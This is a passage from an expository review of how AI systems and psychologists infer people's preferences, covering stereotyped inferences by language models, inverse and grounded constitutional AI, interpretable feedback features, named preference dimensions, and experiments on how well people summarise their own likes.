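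Knowledge of this kind can also break the tie between the company and the chilli in Mara's six dinners. A model trained on a lot of text about meals may favour the company as the explanation, because people usually eat more with friends. That could well be right, though nothing in her record supports it. A language model may also have learned from people's writing the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think any such inference needs. This would explain why its guesses so often seem sensible.

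Consistent with this, propositions from single emails were true nearly as often as those from the full system, and Gemini predicted people's next actions almost as well without their longer history as with it. But the records held more information about each person than a general-purpose model extracted. A LongNAP trained on ten people scored about 0.26 on five others, while models each trained on the person they were predicting averaged 0.38.

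### When the general knowledge is wrong

The first number in the vindaloo calculation, the share of people who like spicy food, depends on which people the learner compares Mara with. If her name or age leads it to start from 10 per cent instead of 40, the same order raises the probability only to 53 per cent. If it starts from 80, the order raises the probability to 98. A stereotype can therefore determine whether one dinner leaves the learner nearly certain or close to undecided, and Mara would see only the resulting statement, without the starting figure.

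Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how far language models go beyond their evidence. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Another language model checked the 143,616 claims in the answers against the three facts. On average, 26 per cent of claims restated a fact, about a third made a one-step common-sense inference, 10.5 per cent relied on a stereotype, and 31 per cent had no basis.

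A claim counted as unsupported even if it happened to be true of the invented person, so the 42 per cent figure is not an error rate. Some tasks also invited guesswork: the share of unsupported claims was 27 per cent for the task about the present and 59 per cent for the one about the flat. But models went beyond the evidence more often for people who fitted a stereotype (45 per cent) than for people who defied one (37 per cent), which suggests that a familiar type makes it easier to fill in missing details.

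*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model that writes the propositions in the general user model, by having it guess the gender, age and country of real people from their conversations with a chatbot. It was often right about country, but it mistook half of the women for men and didn't identify a single user over 45 correctly. Its explanations relied on assumptions such as that people who discuss technical subjects are male and people with modern interests are young. These are guesses about who people are rather than what they like, but a system that is wrong about who someone is will start from the wrong numbers when it estimates what they like.

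Running the model again does not guard against stereotyped guesses, because the same stereotype may produce the same answer each time. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models' guesses about who had asked a question were stable from run to run, and attributed this to the models' prior assumptions.

In a preliminary test, *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 gave more stereotyped answers when written statements about a person's values, such as "this user strongly values family", were added to her demographic profile. The paper's measure of stereotyped answers rose from 81 to 93 per cent, although such statements might be expected to make a model treat her more as an individual. The values came from survey answers that tend to go with age, sex and country, so the statements may just have repeated the profile in other words.

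General knowledge about people is most accurate for those who resemble the majority. If nine in ten people who order a vindaloo like spicy food, a system that assumes they all do will be right 90 per cent of the time and wrong about everyone in the remaining tenth. An average accuracy of 76 or 90 per cent doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on unusual people.

More observations of a person can correct early mistakes if the system revises what it has written. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, models kept profiles of two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. The five models that added guesses fastest removed at most 5 per cent of their earlier ones, though their instructions told them to preserve what they had. If "Mara likes spicy food" stays in her profile, an assistant that uses the profile to suggest dinners will seldom offer her the mild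 meal with friends that could show the statement was wrong.

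## Extracting written statements from choices and reasons

Researchers also use language models to put into words the preferences behind people's choices, usually between pairs of options. This is difficult because two options nearly always differ in more than one way. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Her choice fits the explanation most people would guess, that she wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, but it fits just as well with a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet.

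Suppose we thought beforehand that a student was a thousand times more likely to care about class size than about alphabetical order. If either preference would lead her to choose Brown, her choice is equally probable under both, so by Bayes' rule the ratio is still a thousand to one afterwards. We dismiss alphabetical order because of what we already knew about students. A Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from differences in utility, does not include that knowledge. If its features include both class size and alphabetical order, the two reasons are equally plausible under the model.

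### Compressing choices into principles

Some developers train language models with a constitution, a list of written principles that a model uses to judge which of two answers is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with people's judgments and look for a constitution c, with at most n principles, that lets a language model reproduce as many of them as possible:

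maximise agreement(people's choices, the model's choices given c), subject to |c| ≤ n

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the person and the model pick the same answer.

The method has five steps. First, a language model reads each pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The second step groups principles with similar meanings, and the third keeps one from each group at random. In the fourth, the language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and records whether the principle favours the first answer, the second or neither. The last step drops principles that don't help reproduce the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It then ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

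This ranking favours broad principles. Suppose we have 100 of Mara's restaurant orders, each a choice between two dishes. "Choose the hotter dish" applies to 80 orders and predicts 50 correctly and 30 incorrectly, for a score of 20. "Choose the dish with lamb" applies to 15 and predicts them all correctly, for a score of 15. The principle about heat ranks higher, although it is wrong three times in eight.

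Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on small invented datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to those rules. A language model without a constitution already agreed with most real human judgments, so the researchers reversed every judgment in a set of human comparisons, counting the rejected answer as the preferred one. With a constitution inferred from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed judgments on new pairs, compared with 27 per cent when it picked the better answer without one. With 324 pairs, the figures were 61 and 34 per cent. The principles must therefore have carried information from the choices, since the model usually chose the opposite answer without them.

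GPT-3.5 did no better than chance when given the same constitutions, so the usefulness of a written principle depends on the model that uses it. The researchers also describe a constitution as a "lossy" and non-unique compression, meaning that it leaves out some of what the choices contained and that a different list of principles might work as well.

### Asking for the reason

A language model that sees only a choice may propose a sensible reason that isn't the person's own. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a user told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers asked fairly politely what this meant. The annotator preferred the longer one, which named the two unfamiliar words and asked for more context. In a written explanation, the annotator objected to the tone of the shorter answer, which seemed dismissive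 and a little snarky because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". From the choice alone, a model could easily have inferred a preference for detail.

Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), starts from such explanations. A language model rewrites each one as a general principle, and the method groups similar principles and has the model summarise the five most central in each group. It then scores each summary by how well it predicts people's choices:

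score = correct predictions / (pairs to which the principle is relevant + 9)

The 9 prevents a principle that rarely applies from getting a high score on a few lucky predictions. For Mara's orders, the principle about heat scores 50/89, or 0.56, and the one about lamb scores 15/24, or 0.63. The earlier method ranked the heat principle first, based on the same choices. Which principle comes first depends on whether the analyst values coverage or reliability more.

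Even with reasons attached, choices can't reveal much about a quality that all the options share. If every restaurant Mara goes to is clean, her choices among them won't show that she cares about cleanliness. Bell and colleagues therefore added a second source, a survey in which people, before talking to any of the models in that study, had described how AI systems should behave. Fairness came up in 11.5 per cent of these descriptions but in only 0.7 per cent of the explanations for particular choices. For safety, the figures were 10.7 and 2.5 per cent. There were no choices to test these general values against, so the method favours groups of very similar statements, using similarity as a rough sign of consensus. The final constitution had five principles from each source.

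The researchers showed 51 people the GCAI constitution and one inferred from choices alone. For their own use, 41 preferred the GCAI constitution and 10 preferred the other, and the split was almost the same for governing AI across the United States. On moral grounding, 43 people favoured the GCAI constitution and 2 favoured the other, with 6 ties. But when another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time, the ratings hardly differed between the two. The largest difference, on fairness, favoured the principles inferred from choices alone.

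The two lists cover different topics, which probably explains much of this result. The constitution inferred from choices contains ten slightly different requests for clear, detailed and helpful answers. The GCAI constitution also includes requests for impartiality and for no false or harmful information. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for GCAI. GCAI may therefore have won mainly because of the general values from the survey, with the reasons for particular choices contributing little. Participants also judged which list they liked better, not which better explained the annotators' choices. The "glooben" case shows that a written reason can correct a mistaken inference, but the survey doesn't show how often that happens.

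### Finding the differences first

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first identifies how the options differ, then which of those differences people care about. It calls the first measurable preferences and the second expressed preferences. For example, if every answer in a dataset is equally formal, a preference about formality can't be measured there, even if annotators care about it.

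An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features at a time. This one has 32 features, and about four are active for a typical pair.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another model judges which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if these judgments don't track its values. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

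P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the value of the feature, and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. If β is positive, annotators tend to prefer answers with more of the feature, even after allowing for length. The language model only has to name a difference between the answers, and the annotators' choices are used to test whether it predicts their preferences.

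Across seven datasets, these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices, but the method did not use their explanations. At least one of the active features matched the explanation in 60 per cent of 5,000 cases, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random. Movva and colleagues also compared their ten strongest features on each of five datasets with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features, 43 predicted choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly.

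A description can be accurate and predictive and still suggest the wrong general statement. In the dataset with explanations, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. The choices would also fit a general dislike of sustainability, but three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give answers about sustainability lower scores, even for a user who wants to know about it.

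An average can also hide individual differences. Annotators in the same dataset generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. They made predictions slightly more accurate by estimating a separate weight on this one feature for each annotator, from up to 16 conversations.

Readable features, unlike a bare score, let developers see what they would be training a model to do. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. The researchers reversed the 1,000 judgments in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9 to 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other scores barely changed.

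### Naming the dimensions before anyone chooses

These methods mostly describe large collections of judgments. Wojtowicz and colleagues want to learn one person's preferences from about twenty choices, so they prepare a short list of plausible reasons in advance. Their procedure has five stages:

1. Draw 100 pairs of options, such as films, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. Have a language model imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between them, and write five reasons for preferring each side. Each reason has to be a general taste, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension", that could apply to many films.
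3. Have the model merge the reasons into about 50 themes and condense these into ten or fifteen dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. Have the model compare options on one dimension at a time. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the procedure keeps only consistent answers. A Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a score for each option on each dimension.
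5. Find a way to read these scores off the options' embeddings, which here are lists of 4,096 numbers.

The last stage uses ridge regression. If φ(a) is the embedding of option a and s(a) is its score on a dimension, the procedure looks for the list of weights v that minimises

the sum over all options of (s(a) − v·φ(a))² + α|v|²

The first term measures how badly the weights predict the scores, and the second keeps the weights small. The resulting v is a direction in the space of embeddings, so "humor intensity" can now be calculated from any film's description.

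Nobody has made a choice by this point, and the language model, not the participants, supplies the reasons. The ten dimensions for films include emotional depth, action intensity and suspense. Those for moral dilemmas include privacy, efficiency and adherence to tradition. The procedure also produced fifteen dimensions for wine, including sweetness, acidity and oak, whereas the hidden factors in Chen and colleagues' model of wine sales had no names.

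When a person chooses between two films, the model now describes the difference between them with ten numbers, u, instead of 4,096. It predicts her choice from a weight θ for each dimension:

P(first film preferred) = σ(θ·u)

If the model had to estimate 4,096 weights from twenty choices, a very wide range of weights would fit the choices perfectly. With ten weights, the same choices narrow the range much more. The model also can't attribute a choice to alphabetical order, because no dimension measures it.

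### Letting people edit the inferences

Since the dimensions have names, the system can show people what it would infer from a choice. After each choice, it displays up to three statements, such as "You aren't into action intensity", about the dimensions on which the options differ most. In one version of the interface, people affirm or remove each statement. In the other, they can move each statement to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love".

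Suppose the levels are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and humour comes up in four of Mara's choices. Two of them suggest that she loves it and two that she isn't into it, for an average of (2 + 2 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If she can only remove the two negative statements, they count as 0 and the average rises to 1. If she can pick any of the five levels, she can change both statements to "like", and the average rises to 1.5.

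The system rescales these averages to get a set of weights θ̄ based on her edits. It then looks for the θ that minimises

misfit to her choices + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|²

The second term keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards her edits. The number μ sets the strength of this pull. If μ is 0, the edits have no effect.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Each person made twenty choices. One group saw no statements, a second could affirm or remove statements, and a third could change the statements' level. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the same person's other nineteen.

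| Change to the model | Dilemmas: change in accuracy (points) | Films: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding statements people affirmed or removed | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding statements whose level people could change | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row comes from the group that saw no statements. The other two rows show what the edits added to a model that already used the named dimensions. All the gains are statistically significant, but the small loss on films is not. The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and their advantage faded as it saw more.

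In both experiments, people also preferred a written summary of their preferences that used their edits to one that didn't. They did so more strongly for films, including in the group where affirming and removing statements hadn't improved accuracy. The summaries they saw came from a model that gave the edits more weight than the one used for the table. With that weighting, affirming and removing statements added 1.8 points on dilemmas, and none of the other three gains was statistically significant. So a person's approval of a summary is poor evidence that it predicts her choices. She may like it partly because it repeats what she has just told the system.

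### How much the names add

Ten random directions are a weak baseline, because most of what they measure has nothing to do with why people choose films. Principal components analysis is a stronger baseline, which finds the ten directions along which the options vary most, without using any words. The named dimensions captured less of the variation than the principal components did (58 per cent as much for dilemmas and 47 per cent as much for films), but they predicted choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films.

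So the ways options differ most are not always the ones that matter to people. On dilemmas, the language model's list of likely reasons was a better guide than the statistics of the options. On films, the list did as well as the statistics and had the advantage that people could read and correct it. The experiments compared only sets of ten dimensions, so they don't show how a model using all 4,096 numbers would have done.

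Twenty choices also leave a lot of uncertainty, even with a good list. The researchers simulated participants who cared about only two or three of the named dimensions and chose with some randomness. Without edits, the model predicted 59 per cent of their choices on dilemmas and 65 per cent on films.

The method has had less success with chatbots' answers, the kind of data developers use to train reward models. It found fifteen dimensions, such as conciseness and depth, but they captured 14 per cent as much variation as principal components and overlapped heavily with one another. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these dimensions predict people's choices.

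A list of reasons written in advance can also leave out the one that matters. The film descriptions in the experiment gave the director and the leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions covers them. Suppose Mara will watch anything with a certain actor, who mostly makes comedies. The model would attribute her choices to humour and predict that she'd enjoy comedies without him. She could remove the statement that she loves humour, but the interface would give her no way to name the actor. She could name him if she were asked to write down her reason, as the annotators in Bell and colleagues' data were.

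## How well people summarise their own likes

An assistant that asks people for their reasons, or lets them correct its inferences, relies on people knowing what they like. Psychologists test this by comparing people's summarised preferences, such as "I like spicy food", with their functional preferences, such as how strongly a dish's spiciness predicts how much they like it.

To summarise a liking accurately, a person has to work out how much an attribute has affected her liking in the past. Ledgerwood and colleagues suggest that other animals may never do this. Female satin bowerbirds have a functional preference for males who are good mimics, but nobody knows whether they have any view of mimicry in general.

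Ledgerwood and colleagues avoid calling functional preferences "revealed". They also avoid calling summarised preferences "stated", because researchers can measure what someone thinks of an idea without asking her, for instance from the movements of her facial muscles. The two kinds of preference can differ even when someone acts on her words. Mara might say she likes spiciness and order the hottest dish every time, yet enjoy hot dishes no more than mild ones.

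### Imaginary dates

Mara's opinion of spicy food may come from years of meals, or from what her family and friends say about it. In *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?*, Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood (2019) made up a trait to study how people form such opinions from experience alone. Participants in an online survey imagined living on a planet where people can move objects with their minds, an ability called Melb. They met 24 stick figures, each with a red orb that was larger the more Melb the figure had, and decided whether to date each one. A date with twelve of the figures won 10 points, and a date with the other twelve lost 10. Participants who declined a date still learned how it would have gone, so everyone received the same information.

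For some participants, Melb strongly predicted good dates, averaging 9 among the figures who won them points and 4 among those who lost them points. For others it was a weak predictor, with averages of 7 and 6. Half of the conditions also included a second trait, Flobe (the ability to float), which was almost uncorrelated with Melb. Flobe averaged 8 among good dates and 5 among bad ones. Afterwards, participants answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 9, including how much they valued Melb in a romantic partner.

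Nobody can say what the correct rating of Melb is, but people for whom it predicted good dates should value it more than people for whom it hardly did. The experiment tested whether they do. The table gives average ratings from 364 people. The last column, d, is the difference divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the ratings.

| Traits shown | Melb a strong guide | Melb a weak guide | Difference | d |
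|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melb only | 7.85 | 4.48 | 3.37 | 1.69 |
| Melb and Flobe | 7.59 | 5.89 | 1.70 | 1.12 |

People summarised their experience well when they had one trait to follow. Adding a second trait halved the difference between the groups' ratings of Melb. Nearly all of this change came from the people for whom Melb was a weak guide, who rated it 1.41 points higher when Flobe was present. Flobe predicted good dates better than Melb did for them, so they may have given Melb some of the credit that belonged to Flobe. The researchers suggest that following two traits at once strains memory more.

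Mara's dinners differ in spiciness, company, length and price, among other things. If people make this kind of mistake with two traits, she could sincerely say she likes spiciness when it has made little difference to how much she enjoyed them.

### When a trait is common

In a second experiment, with 358 people, Melb was always 3 units higher among good dates than among bad ones, so it was an equally good guide for everyone, but its average level was 7.5 units in one condition and 5.5 in the other. When Flobe was also present, people rated Melb at 7.10 if it was plentiful and 6.27 if it was scarce (d = 0.44). When Melb was the only trait, the difference was smaller and was reversed, with ratings of 6.39 if it was plentiful and 7.00 if it was scarce. That reversal did not recur in later experiments.

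Eastwick and colleagues thought people might be comparing Melb with Flobe. Flobe averaged 6.5 in both conditions, so Melb stood out beside it only when Melb was plentiful. They tested this with 1,101 people by adding a condition in which Flobe's average matched Melb's.

| Flobe | Melb plentiful | Melb scarce | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always averages 6.5 | 6.88 | 6.26 | 0.32 |
| Average matches Melb's | 6.65 | 6.56 | 0.05 |
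| Absent | 6.66 | 6.46 | 0.08 |

The bias appeared only where Melb stood out against Flobe, as the explanation predicts. But the test of whether the three effects differ gave a p-value of 0.167, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Pooling these results with those of the second experiment lowered the p-value to 0.024, though the second experiment had suggested the explanation in the first place.

A parallel series provides better support. In it, participants watched how another person responded to the dates and then judged how much that person liked Melb. The pooled effect was 0.49 when Flobe's average differed from Melb's and 0.06 when it matched, and the differences between conditions were significant (p = 0.007). So a friend who watches Mara eat may misjudge her tastes in the same way Mara does, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

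The researchers think this bias might explain why men say they value attractiveness in a partner more than women say they do. Yet a review of 95 studies of attractiveness and earning potential found no difference between men and women in how strongly these traits predict their liking for partners. Both sexes rate women as more attractive than men on average, so men who date women meet more attractive people and may conclude that attractiveness matters more to them. This is still speculation, since the experiments gave Melb and Flobe as numbers, and real daters would have to notice without numbers that someone is more attractive than she is, for example, sociable.

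### Crediting the trait for a likeable crowd

*Summarized attribute preferences have unique antecedents and consequences* (da Silva Frost, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied actual liking, using photographs of real faces rather than points won on an imaginary planet. In the first experiment, 94 people who were mainly attracted to women saw 24 women's faces, each with a score for a trait called Reditry. Reditry was an invented name for how babyish a face looked, used so that nobody would already have an opinion of the trait. Participants rated their romantic interest in each face, and then how much they liked Reditry in a partner, on scales from −4 to 4.

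Half of the participants saw faces that earlier raters had liked more. The two sets of faces had a similar spread of Reditry, and Reditry predicted the earlier raters' liking equally well in both.

A person's view of Reditry shouldn't depend on which set she saw. Suppose Mara rates a mild curry 6 and a hot one 8 at a good restaurant, and a mild curry 3 and a hot one 5 at a bad one. Heat adds 2 points at both, so she gets the same evidence at each restaurant about how much she likes spiciness. If she says she likes spiciness more after eating at the good restaurant, she is wrongly attributing some of her enjoyment of the better cooking to the spice.

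The participants seem to have done something like this. On average, they rated Reditry at 0.18 after seeing the likeable faces and at −0.89 after seeing the others (d = 0.60), although their functional preferences were about the same. In a second experiment, 167 people mainly attracted to men saw men's faces, and their average ratings were −0.34 and −1.00 (d = 0.34). Both effect sizes are imprecise, and the second is compatible with anything from almost no effect to one of 0.65. Similar errors are well known from other tasks. For example, people asked whether a chemical helps bacteria survive tend to overestimate its effect when most of the bacteria survive anyway.

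The participants may have been less mistaken than this suggests. Liking an attribute is different from liking the things that have it, and "How much do you like Reditry in a romantic partner?" could refer to either. Someone who took it to mean "How much did you like the faces with a lot of Reditry?" would be right to give a higher rating after the likeable set, because the faces with a lot of Reditry were more likeable in that set.

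The researchers considered a related explanation, that people pay most attention to the faces high in Reditry. They thought the second experiment counted against it, because Reditry hardly predicted liking for men's faces. But high-Reditry faces should still have been more appealing in the likeable set than in the other, because all the faces in that set were. So the experiments don't show whether people misjudged the effect of Reditry or answered a different question. In either case, a learner that hears "I like spicy food" can't tell whether heat made Mara's meals better or her spicy meals happened to be good.

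### Sugar under another name

Alcser-Isais, Smith and Eastwick, in *Inferring one's own attitude toward an unknown attribute*, tested the effect of complexity by giving each of 477 students 14 small cups of cranberry juice with varying amounts of "Barinium", which was really sugar. For 225 of the students, the juices also varied in "Willumite", a tasteless colouring. The students saw the level of each ingredient, rated every juice from 1 to 9, and then rated Barinium itself.

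The correlation between students' functional and summarised preferences was 0.54 when only Barinium varied and 0.35 when the colour varied too. This difference was significant in two of the three statistical tests that the researchers had planned in advance. The juice experiment, which used real tastes and offered no points to win, supports the result from the imaginary dates, though less decisively.

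A low correlation here means that people's summaries did little to distinguish one person from another, not that most people were wrong about themselves. Most of the students liked the sweeter juices better, so a student who said she liked Barinium was probably right, even if her rating was a poor guide to whether she liked it more than other students did.

Someone who says "I like sweetness" also leaves out how much sweetness they like. Among the students who tasted juices that varied only in Barinium, average liking rose from 2.2 for juice with no added sugar to 6.9 at level 4, then fell slightly to 6.6 at level 6, the sweetest. A straight line through the averages rises by 0.73 points per level and would predict that an even sweeter juice would be liked even more. Neither that slope nor a high rating of Barinium shows that people liked sugar only up to a point.

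### From juice to people

Several studies have compared the two kinds of preference for familiar traits in other people. The correlation between them is around 0.20 when participants judge photographs or written descriptions. When participants meet the people they are judging face to face, it is below 0.05 and not reliably different from zero.

To see what these figures mean, take two people at random and guess that the one who reports the stronger liking for a trait is also the one whose liking depends on it more. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the guess will be right this often:

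| What people evaluated | Correlation | Guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Juices varying in sweetness | 0.54 | 68% |
| Juices varying in sweetness and colour | 0.35 | 61% |
| Photographs or descriptions of people | about 0.20 | 56% |
| People met face to face | below 0.05 | below 52% |

If two people on a dating website differ in how much they say they like intelligence, using that difference to predict which of them will respond more to it in person is hardly more accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right 50 per cent of the time.

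Ledgerwood and colleagues had noticed a similar decline across earlier studies, from breakfast cereals through photographs to speed dating, and proposed complexity as the reason. Alcser-Isais and colleagues point out that the cereal evidence came from only 46 people, who imagined tasting the cereals. Their own study is therefore a firmer basis for the simple end of the range. At the complex end, a live date differs from a photograph in more than the number of traits. People on dates also worry about being rejected, which may leave them less attention for working out what they like.

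Poor measurement could also explain some of the weak match, because random error makes correlations look weaker than they are. In the experiments on Reditry, people rated only 24 or 40 faces, and the reliability of their functional preferences never exceeded 0.52, where 1 would mean no random error. In a later experiment, da Silva Frost and colleagues used 100 photographs from real dating profiles and two familiar traits, intelligence and confidence. Reliability rose to between 0.71 and 0.80, but the correlations were still only 0.18 for intelligence and 0.08 for confidence.

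The standard correction for random error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For intelligence, with reliabilities of about 0.74 for the functional preference and 0.89 for the summary, this gives

0.18 / √(0.74 × 0.89) ≈ 0.22

For confidence, the figure corrected for random error is about 0.10, so random error doesn't explain the weak match with photographs. It may explain more of the weak match face to face, because people can't meet as many others as they can view in photographs. The researchers describe a reliable measure for live encounters as one of the field's next great challenges.

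There is another reason not to conclude that people are badly wrong about what they like. Someone who says she likes intelligence in a partner presumably means actual intelligence, but a photograph only shows who looks intelligent. The intelligence scores also came from other raters, so a participant's functional preference would not reflect her attraction to faces that she alone found intelligent. Stated and functional preferences might match more closely if participants scored the traits themselves.

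Participants had known about intelligence and confidence all their lives, yet their summaries of how much they liked these traits matched their responses to photographs only weakly. This helps to answer the objection that people summarised their liking for invented traits such as Melb and Reditry poorly because they had only a few minutes to learn about them and no reason to expect to use what they learned.

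The samples also limit the results. The studies of dates and faces used paid online workers in the United States. Most participants in the face studies were White, as were all the faces in the Reditry experiments. Paul Eastwick is an author of all four papers, so replications by independent groups would be especially valuable.

### What each kind of preference predicts

A summary that reflects experience poorly can still predict what someone will do. Da Silva Frost and colleagues had 570 people rate 40 men's faces and give their opinion of Reditry, then asked them about dating websites. Participants rated their interest in joining one website, which was described as offering partners in the top 30 per cent for Reditry. They also chose between two others shown only as screenshots, one with six faces high in Reditry and the other with six faces low in it. The table shows how strongly each kind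 of preference was related to liking the high-Reditry website, with the other kind held constant.

| | Website described in words | Websites sampled through faces |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised preference | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Functional preference | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Summaries predicted interest in the described website but not in the sampled ones (0.02). Functional preferences did slightly better on the sampled websites (0.09), but this relationship is still very weak, and the difference was not statistically significant.

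The split was clearer in the dating profile experiment, which had 555 participants. For described websites, summaries had standardised effects of 0.37 for intelligence and 0.39 for confidence, compared with 0.06 and 0.02 for functional preferences. For sampled websites, where people could see the faces, functional preferences had odds ratios of 2.51 for intelligence and 3.94 for confidence, compared with 1.45 and 1.42 for summaries. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so summaries still helped a little.

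The result for described websites is less impressive than it looks, because a participant who says that she likes Reditry in a partner, and then that she would join a website for partners high in Reditry, has answered nearly the same question twice. In the dating-profile experiment, the researchers got similar results when they asked people to choose between two described websites instead of rating each one. The rating scale therefore doesn't explain the result, but the wording of the two questions still overlapped.

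An earlier study described by Ledgerwood and colleagues avoids this problem. Participants read a person's dating profile and then met that person. Their summaries of their own likes predicted how much they desired the person after reading the profile, but not after they met.

The division was less clear in the juice study. At the end, the students chose between two collections of juice to take home, one sweeter than the other. Some saw pictures of the juices labelled with their Barinium levels, and the rest tasted them without labels. Both kinds of preference predicted the choice in both conditions, but functional preferences generally predicted it better. Functional preferences were also better predictors with labels than without, which Alcser-Isais and colleagues had not expected.

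One possible reason is that the students had just tasted 14 juices while seeing their Barinium levels. A label reading "5" could remind them of a particular taste, whereas someone reading about an unfamiliar website has no such memory. If so, whether people rely on their summaries depends on what experience they can recall, as well as on whether they are choosing from a description.

Choices can also influence how people summarise their likes. Ledgerwood and colleagues cite research in which people chose between two applicants for a job such as police chief. People tended to rate an attribute such as education as more desirable if the applicant they favoured had it. This matters for methods that ask people to explain a past choice, like the one that turned annotators' explanations into principles for a chatbot. Someone's explanation can correct a language model's guess about her reasons and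 still be partly a justification she thought of afterwards.

In the experiment where people corrected statements about their taste in films, they chose between written descriptions, which is the situation in which summaries should predict best. So the gains in accuracy show that people's corrections can help predict which film they will pick, but not that they can help predict how much they will enjoy watching it.

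If Mara says she likes spicy food, an assistant can use this to predict which restaurant she'll pick from a guide, but should be less sure that she'll enjoy the meal. Da Silva Frost and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people may get caught in a "cycle of disappointment", working hard to get into situations that match their ideas of what they like and then enjoying them less than they expected. A summary can also keep people from the experiences that would correct it. In an example from Eastwick and colleagues, someone tells his estate agent to show him only spacious apartments, so he may never see a smaller one he would have liked.

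## Whether learned preferences carry over to new situations

Even if Mara summarises her past dinners perfectly, the summary may not hold somewhere new. Suppose she moves to a city where she knows nobody. "Mara likes spicy food" and "Mara likes eating with friends" led to similar predictions about her old dinners, but they lead to different predictions about a hot curry eaten alone, which is now a common dinner for her. An assistant that learned from her old life has to work out which statement still holds.

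### Inferring one value from another

People also care about things they have never had occasion to act on. De Font-Reaulx wants his bedroom to be free of scorpions, but he has never had to run from one, so nobody could have learned this by watching him. This is an example of the problem he calls value generalization, in which a learner can be right about everything a person has shown or said and still have to guess the rest. The problem gets worse as systems become more powerful. A program that picks the next song needs information only about someone's taste in music, but one that can change much more of the world needs information about what people think of many more outcomes, including some that have never happened.

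Statistics can help predict some preferences in new situations. Spotify, for example, uses a person's listening history and other people's to predict whether she will like an unfamiliar band. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for values that depend on personal circumstances, or for unprecedented events, for which there are no past records to learn from.

His solution relies on people valuing many things as means to others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. Conversely, if we know that she dislikes having the flu and believes the vaccine works, we can predict that she'll get the shot.

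De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus its impact on every other outcome it affects:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

For an outcome x that either happens or doesn't, his definition of impact simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o) − P(x if not o))

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90 to 96 per cent. The vaccine is then worth 100 × 0.06 = 6 to her. If she instead believes she is already immune, the vaccine is worth nothing to her.

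The formula can predict when a preference won't carry over. Suppose Mara likes going to a curry house only because it raises her chance of seeing her friends from 20 to 70 per cent. Seeing them is worth 10 to her, so the curry house is worth 5. If her friends move away, the two probabilities become equal and the curry house's value falls to 0. A learner that had recorded only "Mara likes that curry house" would keep sending her there.

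De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked this structure because they represent values as utility functions. A utility function can give vaccination a high number but can't show that Miriam wants it to avoid the flu. He warns that inverse reinforcement learning might wrongly treat vaccination as rewarding to her in itself. But an analyst can allow for both explanations by giving the learner a model of how vaccines prevent flu, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools for this.

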